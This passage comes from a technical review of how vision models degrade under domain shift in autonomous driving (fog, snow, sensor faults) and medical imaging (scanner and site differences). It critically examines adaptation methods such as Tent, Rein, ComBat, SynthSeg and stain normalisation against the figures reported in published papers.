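where p is the probability of each class and the sum runs over all classes. If the network gives a pixel a 60% chance of being road and 40% of being pavement, H is 0.67. At 99% and 1%, it is 0.06.

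For each batch of images, Tent recalculates the average and spread of the network's internal features, which fog or darkness may have changed. It then lowers the average entropy of the network's predictions by adjusting only a small set of parameters that rescale and shift those features.

A low-entropy prediction can still be wrong. If the network gives wet road a 60% chance of being pavement, Tent may push that to 99%. Tent can also reach very low entropy by assigning the same class to almost everything. Driving makes this more likely because consecutive frames look alike. A few minutes of snowy motorway contain hardly any pedestrians, so the updates do little to preserve the network's ability to recognise them.

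Later methods limit the damage. EATA (2022) skips images whose predictions are too uncertain or too similar to earlier ones, and discourages changes to parameters that mattered for the original task. CoTTA (2022) trains on labels from a slowly updated teacher network, as DAFormer does, and averages the teacher's predictions over several altered versions of an image when confidence is low. It also resets a small random share of the parameters to their original values at each step, so the network can't drift indefinitely.

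Updating the network in the car takes computing time. Calculating an update takes roughly twice as long as making a prediction, so updating on every frame would about triple the work. Updating also makes safety testing harder, because two cars that left the factory with the same network would soon have different ones.

### Do foundation models make adaptation unnecessary?

Large pretrained backbones have considerably reduced the need for adaptation. In *Rein++*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested one method with and without unlabelled target images. Rein-G, the version without them, freezes the pretrained backbone and inserts small trainable modules between its layers. For DINOv2-Large, these modules contain about 3 million parameters, compared with 304 million in the backbone. Rein-A adds self-training on the unlabelled target images.

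Rein-G, trained only on Cityscapes, scored 77.6 on ACDC's test images: 76.4 in fog, 78.2 in rain, 79.5 in snow and 70.6 at night. Rein-A, which also trained on unlabelled ACDC images, scored 77.7 with the DINOv2-Large backbone and 78.4 with the larger DINOv2-Giant. Adding the unlabelled images seems to have raised the score by less than one point, although the paper does not name Rein-G's backbone for the 77.6 result and the training settings differed.

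These night results are much better than the 57.9 of the Cityscapes-only network described earlier. Part of the difference may come from the choice of images, because Rein-G with DINOv2-Large scored only 71.9 on ACDC's validation set.

Adaptation appears to help more on that validation set. *Rein++* reports a best score of 76.9 for Rein-A, 5 points above Rein-G. But the paper reports the same score for adapting from video-game images to Cityscapes, so the table may be mislabeled.

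Freezing the backbone helps some pretrained models but not others. DINOv2-Large scored 71.5 on the ACDC validation images with a frozen backbone and 68.9 when fully retrained, but freezing lowered EVA02's score from 69.4 to 59.1. DINOv2's features apparently already suit street scenes, and retraining on a few thousand clear images makes them less general.

### Changing the weather but not the road

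Segmentation scores don't measure how well a car would drive. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested planners, which are networks that turn camera images into a path for the car to follow. They used an image generator, Flux, to make ten new versions of each of 2,304 recorded scenes, including heavy rain, heavy snow, sunset and dust. The road, the other vehicles and the correct path stayed nearly the same, so any drop in driving performance should come from the change in appearance alone.

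The experiment covered three kinds of planner. LTF calculates a single path, DiffusionDrive gradually refines several noisy ones, and GTRS-Dense chooses from a long list of candidates. The score combines avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, progress and comfort. The table shows how far the score fell on five styles that none of the planners had trained on.

| Planner | Ordinary backbone | Ordinary backbone, also trained on five other styles | Frozen DINOv3 backbone |
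|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Training on generated styles helped, but using a frozen DINOv3 backbone helped more and required no generated images. With this backbone, the planners' scores on the original scenes stayed about the same or rose slightly.

The ordinary backbones were different networks, so this table can't separate the benefit of DINOv3 from the benefit of freezing it. A smaller test isolated the effect of freezing by using the same version of DINOv3 in both conditions. The planner's score fell by 7.5% when the researchers retrained the backbone with the rest of the network, and by 2.2% when they froze it. Both planners had scored 86.4 on the original images, so a test in familiar conditions would not have revealed the difference.

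Some of the ordinary planners' losses may reflect caution rather than error. GTRS-Dense's progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9, but slowing down in heavy snow is often sensible, and the benchmark compares its path with one a person drove in the original weather. LTF also stayed within the drivable area in fewer scenes, 87.5% compared with 92.4%, which caution is less likely to explain.

The benchmark probably makes bad weather look easier than it is. The generator is set to preserve the scene, so it won't hide a pedestrian in fog, and the road never becomes slippery. The styles also include a vintage photograph and a toy-like simulator image, which don't occur on real roads. The results are good evidence that DINOv3's features are stable when colours and textures change, but weak evidence about driving in a snowstorm.

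Model size is another obstacle. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a frozen DINOv3 model with 7 billion parameters matched the best earlier segmentation result on a benchmark of everyday scenes. At two bytes per parameter, the backbone alone would take 14 GB of a car's memory, compared with about 0.6 GB for DINOv2-Large. Large models can also be too slow for a moving car, as the BLIP-2 network was in Mallak and Maalouf's tests.

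### Combining camera, lidar and radar

Another sensor may detect an object that isn't visible in the camera's image. Suppose a camera detects 90% of cars in clear weather and 20% in thick fog, while radar detects 80% in both, and their misses are independent. A system that accepts a detection from either sensor finds 98% of cars in clear weather and 84% in fog. A system that requires a detection from both finds 72% and 16%. Accepting either sensor's detections also means accepting false alarms from both, so neither rule is best in all conditions.

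Most fusion networks learn from training data how to combine sensors. A network trained on clear days may learn to rely on the camera to detect pedestrians and keep doing so in fog. Bijelic and colleagues addressed this problem in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), using recordings from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. Their network combines camera, lidar, radar and a gated infrared camera, which sends out its own light pulses. It gives more influence to sensors whose measurements contain more information, as estimated from their entropy. They trained it on clear-weather data and tested it in real fog and snow, where it did better than single sensors and simpler fusion methods.

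Losing one sensor can make a network fail completely if its use of the other sensors depends on the lost one. Many early camera-lidar detectors used lidar points to choose where to look in the image, so they found nothing when the lidar failed, even if the camera still worked. *BEVFusion: A Simple and Robust LiDAR-Camera Fusion Framework* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that processes the data from each sensor separately and then combines the results. Under simulated lidar faults, it kept far more of its accuracy than the earlier designs.

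Engineers can also prepare a network for such faults by blanking out one sensor at random during training. But a camera with its lens half covered in slush still produces a plausible image, which is harder to recognise as a fault than a blank one. The blocked frames in the K-Radar dataset show that weather can disable a camera often enough for this to matter.

### ROADVIEW's results

ROADVIEW, a European research project with 15 partners and a budget of €9.7 million, worked on these problems for four years and presented its results in Roding, Germany, on 19 August 2026. Its clearest published figures are for a filter that removes false lidar points caused by rain, fog and snow. *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*, a summary from CCAM, the European partnership for automated mobility, reports that the filter improved segmentation by about 5% and object detection by up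 to 2%.

Such small gains are plausible because a filter removes false points but can't restore the ones that fog or snow blocked. A detector may also ignore isolated false points without a filter, because they don't look like a car. False points harm segmentation more, because it has to assign a class to every point.

The project also developed fusion that adapts to the weather, and software to estimate visibility and road grip and adjust the car's speed. CCAM gives no figures for these, so they can't yet be compared with the filter or other fusion methods.

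ROADVIEW's test facilities may prove as useful as its software. Unlike a road, the weather hall in Roding can repeat the same conditions for every sensor. It can produce up to 120 mm of rain per hour and fog with a visibility of about 7 m. In such fog, only about 0.25% of a lidar pulse would survive the round trip to an object 7 m away. The project also released Snowy Scenes, a dataset of more than 22,000 samples from several sensors, recorded in real snow in Finland.

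### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Needed beforehand | Extra demands on the car | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | Images of each condition and hours of labelling for each | None | Real images, tested offline |
| Simulated weather | Labelled clear images and estimated depth | None | Mixed results on real images; larger gains on generated ones |
| Self-training | Unlabelled images of the target conditions | None | Real images, tested offline |
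| Test-time adaptation | A trained network | Computing for updates while driving | Image benchmarks |
| Frozen pretrained backbone | A pretrained model and labelled clear images | Usually more memory and computing | Real images for segmentation, generated ones for planning |
| Sensor fusion | Matching recordings from all sensors | Extra sensors and calibration | Recorded drives and simulated faults |
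| Lidar filtering | Examples or rules for recognising false points | A little computing | ROADVIEW's own tests |

A company can combine several of these methods. Rein-A uses self-training with a frozen backbone, and with DINOv2-Large it stores only 0.09 GB of new parameters for each set of conditions. Training took 16.7 hours on one graphics processor, far less effort than labelling 100 images. A company that already has clear-weather labels could therefore sensibly start with a frozen backbone and self-training, then label a few hundred images from the conditions where the network still fails. If the camera's view is completely blocked, the remaining options are to use another sensor or keep the car off the road.

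Most of this evidence comes from images or recorded drives, where the network's mistakes don't affect what the car does next. The average score (mIoU) can also be a poor guide to safety, because it weights sky and people equally. ICM scored 77.4 for sky, compared with 95.6 for WA2Net, which lowered ICM's mIoU by about one point. But ICM scored higher for people (77.2 compared with 72.8) and riders (60.4 compared with 50.2), so its advantage for driving is probably greater than its 1.9-point lead in mIoU.

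## What recovers the lost performance in medical imaging?

Hospitals usually know which machine produced an image, so they can adapt a model to that machine before relying on the model. Sometimes this takes few new labels.

### Retraining only the part that sees the scan

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, describe a system that DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. From an OCT scan of the retina, it recommends one of four levels of urgency, ranging from observation only to urgent referral. It works in two stages:

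1. A segmentation network assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and image artefacts.
2. A classification network receives only this tissue map and recommends a referral.

The researchers trained the first network on 877 scans from Topcon machines. People had outlined the tissues on only about three of the 128 slices in each scan. The second network learned from the tissue maps of 14,884 scans with known referral decisions. On 997 new patients scanned on Topcon machines, the system was wrong in 5.5% of cases. The two best of eight experts, who saw only the same scans, were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8%.

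The error rate rose to 46.6% (54 of 116 patients) on scans from another manufacturer's machine, the Heidelberg Spectralis. The segmentation network misclassified unfamiliar-looking tissue as additional retinal layers. The system runs five copies of this network, and their maps differed strongly on these scans, which could have served as a warning.

The researchers then collected 152 Spectralis scans with outlines on 527 slices, and retrained the segmentation network on these and the Topcon scans. They left the classification network unchanged. The system made four errors in the 116 patients, or 3.4%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%, so the system was probably about as accurate on the new machine as on the old one, not better.

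This worked because a new scanner changes how tissue looks, but not which tissues indicate disease. Once the first network produces similar maps from both machines, what the second network learned from 14,884 scans still applies. The new labels were also easier to obtain, because an expert can outline tissue by looking at the scan but has to check the patient's later records to find the right referral decision.

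On the original machine, the two-stage design and a single network that went straight from scan to recommendation both had an error rate of 5.5%. The advantage of the two-stage design was that adapting it to another machine required no new referral decisions.

A smaller test used 61 scans from a third machine, a Zeiss Cirrus. The original system got ten wrong (16.4%), and retraining the segmentation network with six labelled scans reduced the errors to six (9.8%). All three machines belonged to Moorfields, so these tests don't measure how the system would do with another hospital's patients. The design also can't help with a disease whose signs the map leaves out, such as fine texture within a tissue.

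### How few local labels are enough?

Ko, Anisimov and colleagues (2026), in *XSSR*, tested how well a network can outline the prostate on MRI after training on a few labelled slices. Their method chooses which slices people should label, with a limit of 57 out of 1,159 (5%). The table compares its Dice scores at five hospital sites with those from training on all the labels.

| Site | Scanner | 57 labelled slices | All labels | Share kept |
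|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2CVB | Siemens, 3 tesla | 0.904 | 0.952 | 95.0% |
| BMC | Philips, 1.5 tesla | 0.882 | 0.909 | 97.0% |
| UCL | Siemens, 1.5 and 3 tesla | 0.855 | 0.872 | 98.1% |
| HK | Siemens, 1.5 tesla | 0.832 | 0.897 | 92.8% |
| BIDMC | GE, 3 tesla, coil in the rectum | 0.774 | 0.916 | 84.5% |

Ko and colleagues attribute the poor result at BIDMC to how much its equipment differs from that of the source site, which used a Siemens 3-tesla scanner. This explanation is doubtful, because the source site's images were used only to train a second network that helped choose the slices, not the segmentation network. The difference in equipment may still have led to a poor choice of slices. Or the segmentation network may need more examples from BIDMC, because the coil deforms the prostate and brightens the tissue next to it.

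The share of labels in this table may also be higher than 5%. When the researchers scored all five sites together, the network reached only 0.760, or 82.8% of the score with all labels. That is lower than the score at any single site, which is impossible if both results come from the same network and test images. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The single-site tests may have used 57 labelled slices from each site, about a quarter of an average site's slices. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since the combined test with 20% of slices labelled kept 93.7% of the full score, close to the 93.5% average of the five shares in the table.

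Choosing slices carefully made less difference than spreading them across scanners. With 5% of slices labelled, the selection method scored 0.760 and random selection 0.735, but the method scored only 0.732 when the researchers repeated the experiment. Random selection did better with 10% and 50% of slices labelled. When the researchers removed the part of the method that favours varied slices, its score fell to 0.350 because most of the chosen slices came from one site, a problem that random selection avoids automatically.

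Easier tasks need even fewer labels. A network trained on 22 selected and labelled chest X-rays outlined the lungs with a Dice score of 0.945, compared with 0.952 for one trained on all 453. When the 22 were chosen at random, the score was 0.938.

### Training on random synthetic scans

SynthSeg, which Billot and colleagues published in 2023, needs no labels from the new scanner. It outlines the structures of the brain, and it learns from artificial images that its software generates from label maps, in which every point carries the name of a structure. For each training image, the software follows these steps:

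1. Rotate, stretch and warp a label map at random, so that the brain's size and shape vary.
2. Choose a random average brightness and spread for each structure, and fill the structure with random values from that range.
3. Add smooth, uneven shading like that of an MRI coil, and alter the brightness curve.
4. Choose a random slice thickness and spacing, blur the image and discard detail to match, then interpolate it back to full resolution.
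5. Train the network to recover the warped label map from the finished image.

White matter may be brighter than grey matter in one training image and darker in the next. The network therefore can't learn that white matter is bright, as a network trained only on adults' T1-weighted scans would. It has to rely on the shapes and relative positions of structures, which don't depend on the repetition or echo time. Many of the training images look unlike anything a real scanner would produce, but that does no harm as long as real scans fall within the random range.

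Billot and colleagues tested SynthSeg on 5,000 real scans of six types, including CT, at ten resolutions. On T1-weighted scans, its Dice score was 0.88, slightly below the 0.91 of conventional networks trained on real scans from the same dataset. But it also worked on other MRI contrasts without retraining, and did better on them than methods that adapt to unlabelled target scans. CT was the hardest type because grey and white matter differ by only about 10 Hounsfield units, which makes the boundary between them hard to find even for a network that accepts any contrast.

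The label maps have to include everything that matters in the image. If none of them contains a tumour, the network will label a real tumour as some healthy structure. The approach is also harder to use for diagnosis. Software can fill an outline of the hippocampus with random grey values, but it can't generate the texture of an early cancer from an outline alone.

### Correcting measurements with ComBat

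Many brain studies use measurements from scans, such as the volume or thickness of a region, instead of the images themselves. ComBat corrects such measurements for differences between sites. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic introduced it in 2007 for gene data from different laboratory batches, and Fortin and colleagues later applied it to brain MRI. For a person of age x at site s, it models a measurement y as

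y = α + βx + γ_s + δ_s·ε

Here α is a baseline and β is the change per year of age. The site's scanner adds a shift γ_s and multiplies the remaining variation between people, ε, by a scale δ_s. The corrected value removes the shift and the scale but keeps the effect of age:

corrected y = α + βx + (y − α − βx − γ_s)/δ_s

Leaving out age can erase a real difference. Suppose the cortex, the brain's outer layer, thins by 0.005 mm a year. The average age is 30 at site A and 70 at site B. The scanner at B overestimates everyone's cortical thickness by 0.05 mm. The table shows the average thickness in millimetres, with A as the reference site.

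| | Site A | Site B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True thickness | 2.80 | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| Measured thickness | 2.80 | 2.65 | 0.15 |
| Corrected without age | 2.80 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Corrected with age | 2.80 | 2.60 | 0.20 |

If the model doesn't include age, the software attributes the whole 0.15 mm difference to the scanner and adds it to everyone's measurement at B. A typical 70-year-old's cortex then seems as thick as a 30-year-old's, and a model meant to detect thinning caused by dementia may miss it.

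With age in the model, the software compares people within each site and estimates that the cortex thins by 0.005 mm a year. The predicted difference over 40 years is therefore 0.20 mm. The measured difference is 0.05 mm smaller, so the software attributes 0.05 mm to the scanner at B and subtracts it. Standard ComBat moves both sites towards a common average instead of using one as the reference, but the corrected difference is the same.

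Similarly, if measurements among people of the same age vary 1.2 times as much at B as at A, the scale δ is 1.2 for B. For someone at B who measures 0.06 mm above the average for their age, dividing that difference by 1.2 reduces it to 0.05 mm.

ComBat can separate the effects of age and scanner only if ages vary within each site, and preferably overlap between sites. If everyone at A were 30 and everyone at B were 70, no calculation could distinguish age-related thinning from a scanner effect. ComBat also preserves only the effects of variables included in its model. If B has more patients with dementia and the model includes only age, the correction will remove part of the effect of dementia. Adding the diagnosis would solve this in a research study, but not for a new patient whose diagnosis has yet to be predicted.

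At small sites, a few unusual people can distort the estimated shift. ComBat reduces this distortion by estimating the shifts for many measurements together and pulling extreme ones towards the site's average shift.

Training a network to ignore the site can cause the same error as a correction that doesn't account for age. Abdelsamea and colleagues warn that forcing a network's features to be the same at every site may suppress diagnostically important differences between patient groups.

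### Stain normalisation and invented lesions

Pathologists' slides vary in colour, and stain normalisation tries to recolour them as if one laboratory had prepared them all. It relies on how stain absorbs light. If a pixel transmits a share I/I₀ of the light in one colour channel, its optical density is

D = −log(I/I₀) = h·H + e·E

H and E describe how strongly haematoxylin and eosin absorb a given colour, and h and e are the amounts of each stain in a pixel. The software estimates H and E from the whole slide, calculates h and e for every pixel, and then rebuilds the image using the H and E of a reference slide. The tissue's structure stays the same because each pixel keeps its original amounts of each stain.

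The estimate can fail if a slide contains little of one stain or has a third colour, such as brown pigment or a pathologist's ink. Many versions also adjust the amounts of stain to match the reference, which creates the same problem as correcting for site without accounting for age. A slide full of tumour has more cell nuclei than healthy tissue and is therefore bluer, so matching its average colour to a healthy reference may make the nuclei too pale.

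An alternative to normalising stain colours is to vary them at random during training, so that the network learns not to depend on them. *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (Tellez and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on tissue from nine laboratories. With most types of normalisation, adding random colour changes greatly improved accuracy on slides from unfamiliar laboratories. Converting slides to greyscale removes hue altogether, and it helped in the breast cancer test by Srisermphoak and colleagues.

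Image translation is more powerful than recolouring, but riskier. A network called a generator alters scans from hospital A until a second network can no longer distinguish them from scans from hospital B. This goal does not separate the look of the scanner from signs of disease. Suppose half of the scans from A show a tumour, but only 5% of those from B do. For the translated scans to match B's perfectly, the generator would have to remove the tumour from 45 of every 50 scans that show one. A generator translating B's scans to match A's would have to add tumours to scans of healthy brains.

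In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), Cohen, Luck and Honari varied the share of tumour scans in the training data for brain MRI translation, and the networks added or removed tumours accordingly. Some translation methods also require a second generator to turn the translated image back into the original, but this doesn't reliably prevent these errors, because the first generator can leave traces of a removed tumour in faint patterns that the second uses to restore it. Balancing the proportion of disease in the two training sets reduces the risk. Using translated images only for training, with their original labels, keeps altered scans away from the diagnosing doctor, but labels that no longer match the images can still harm the model.

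### When nothing is known about the new hospital

A developer may have no scans, labelled or unlabelled, from the hospitals that will use a model. Domain generalisation methods are meant for this situation, but their record in medicine is poor. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization In Clinical Settings* (2021) compared eight of them and found that, on real medical images, they gave no significant gain over ordinary training. Some did help when the researchers deliberately added certain kinds of bias to the data.

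Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta (2026), in *Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments*, report more failures. In one, at the Mayo Clinic, a network had to detect narrowed heart arteries from an electrocardiogram (ECG) taken during exercise, which records the heart's electrical activity. The researchers trained it on images of ECGs from 2010 and tested it on 200 other patients from that year and 92 from 2025. The table also shows two versions of their own alternative. Its columns give the positive predictive value and the negative predictive value, which is the share of negative results that are right.

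| Model | Positive, 2010 | Positive, 2025 | Negative, 2010 | Negative, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 79.0% | 46.0% | 81.8% | 49.0% |
| Alternative with experts' restrictions | 91.2% | 75.0% | 93.0% | 76.0% |
| Alternative without them | 82.3% | 71.5% | 79.0% | 72.0% |

By 2025, the ordinary network had become useless, as 46% of the patients it flagged had narrowed arteries, compared with 51% of those it cleared. A change in how common the disease was could not have caused this by itself, because if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, flagged patients would still have been more likely to have the disease than cleared ones.

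Banerjee and colleagues attribute the failure to a change in referral policy in 2012. Before then, patients without a particular ECG sign did not have their arteries examined, so the 2010 data contained few ill patients without that sign. This is strong evidence that a model can fail when the mix of patients changes, but we can learn little from it about scanners.

The alternative also lost a good deal of accuracy, and expert knowledge explains little of its lead. Its restricted version uses only the five ECG leads and the level of exertion that experts consider most informative. On the 2025 patients, the restricted version's positive predictive value was 29 points higher than the ordinary network's, and the version without either restriction was 25.5 points higher. The 3.5-point difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance, since there were only 92 patients. Most of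 the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from converting the images back into signals over time or from using a different network.

The second deployment used brain activity scans to find where epileptic seizures start. The alternative combined a network with rules about where seizure activity appears in the brain. When trained on scans from a children's hospital in Phoenix and tested on scans from the University of North Carolina, it had an F1 score of 0.949, compared with 0.807 for the best ordinary network. With the sites swapped, it scored 0.856, compared with 0.761 for the best ordinary network, which was a different network this time.

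Banerjee and colleagues conclude that state-of-the-art methods for single-domain generalisation failed in both deployments, but they compared only ordinary networks there. They included methods designed to generalise only in their test on diabetic retinopathy. The appendix to *Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments* gives results for networks trained on one retinal dataset and tested on three others. The table shows the networks' average accuracy in sorting images into five grades of disease.

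| Trained on | Best other method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | 62.5% | 74.4% |
| APTOS | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| Messidor | 55.9% | 67.1% |
| Messidor-2 | 62.1% | 71.7% |

The existing methods clearly did badly, but the alternative was not consistently better, despite the paper's claim. On the transfer from EyePACS to APTOS, it scored 73.2% and a rival scored 75.1%. From APTOS to Messidor, it reached only 49.0%. Its scores of 78–80% on EyePACS are also less impressive than they look, because about 73% of the images in that dataset's public training set show no retinopathy, and a program that called every eye healthy would get all of those right.

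The comparison also favours the alternative because that method uses MedGemma, a large model whose training already included retinal images, and a separate detector trained to find lesions. Its advantage may come as much from this additional data as from expert rules.

*Human Knowledge Integrated Multi-modal Learning for Single Source Domain Generalization* (Banerjee, Thakur and Gupta, 2026) reports that a related system from the same group averaged 69.2% accuracy across eight retinopathy datasets, 9.4% better than the strongest competitor, but led by only 1.8% on the seizure task.

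### Do foundation models remove scanner effects?

Older pathology networks were much less accurate on slides from a scanner they hadn't been trained on. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) measured how well networks found dividing cells in breast cancer slides from four scanners. The average F1 score was 0.683 when the training and test slides came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training slides all came from one other scanner.

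Foundation models still encode which scanner made an image, although training on huge slide collections was supposed to reduce this sensitivity. *Scanner-induced domain shifts undermine the robustness of pathology foundation models* (Thiringer and colleagues, January 2026) compared scans of identical tissue sections from several machines and found that the models' features differed clearly by scanner. According to the summary in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), AUC stayed largely stable, but calibration changed with the scanner, and larger models were not reliably more robust.

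A stable AUC is therefore only partly reassuring. A hospital that uses a fixed threshold could still have the problem seen in mammography, where scores from a new scanner needed aligning.

*Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (Gustafsson, 2024) reports that pathology foundation models used to grade prostate cancer were more sensitive to changes in the images than to changes in how common each cancer grade was.

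Fine-tuning on slides from several scanners can reduce scanner bias. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found this bias in existing foundation models and reduced it by adding a contrastive loss while training a model for a particular task. Such a loss generally trains a network to produce similar features for matching images and distinct features for different ones.

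*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) also uses fine-tuning to make these models more robust. If a new scanner shifted a model's features by the same amount on every slide, a hospital could correct the shift more simply by subtracting each scanner's average features, much as ComBat subtracts γ. Subtracting the averages could also remove part of the disease signal if one scanner serves the cancer clinic, unless the averages come from the same slides scanned on both machines.

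Variety in the original training data may also help. *HERO* (2026) introduces a model trained on about 575,000 slides from three scanner platforms. The model had the highest robustness index on PathoROB, a benchmark for such shifts, although its closest competitors had trained on far larger archives. This result comes from the model's developers, and it doesn't show that the mix of scanners caused the improvement, because the models differ in other ways.

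Outside pathology, *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (Basu, 2026) tested how well the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained mainly on ordinary photographs, could outline the spleen in 1,051 CT slices from 41 scans. Basu then made ten altered versions of the slices by adding noise or blur, reducing the resolution, or changing the contrast or brightness. The average Dice score was 0.9145 on the original slices. No alteration changed it by more than 0.008, and eight of the ten raised it slightly.

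The test was too easy to show that SAM works on images from a new scanner. Basu gave it a box drawn exactly around the true spleen in each slice, which supplied the organ's position, height and width. Filling in the whole box would give a Dice score of 0.88 for an oval organ. Hospital software would have to find the spleen first, and a change of scanner could disrupt that step.

A stable model can still be inaccurate. Given the same kind of box, SAM scored only 0.515 for brain tumours on MRI and 0.396 for cell nuclei on stained slides. Foundation models trained on medical images do not solve every mismatch either. The chest X-ray models, for example, did not fully carry over from adults to children.

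Simulated changes are another weakness, because they reproduce each difference between scanners separately and may make it too large or too small. Soliman's simulated kernel changed nodule measurements nearly four times as much as a real one did. A better test of SAM would use pairs of images computed from the same raw CT data, or scans of the same patients on two machines, with software-drawn boxes on each image.
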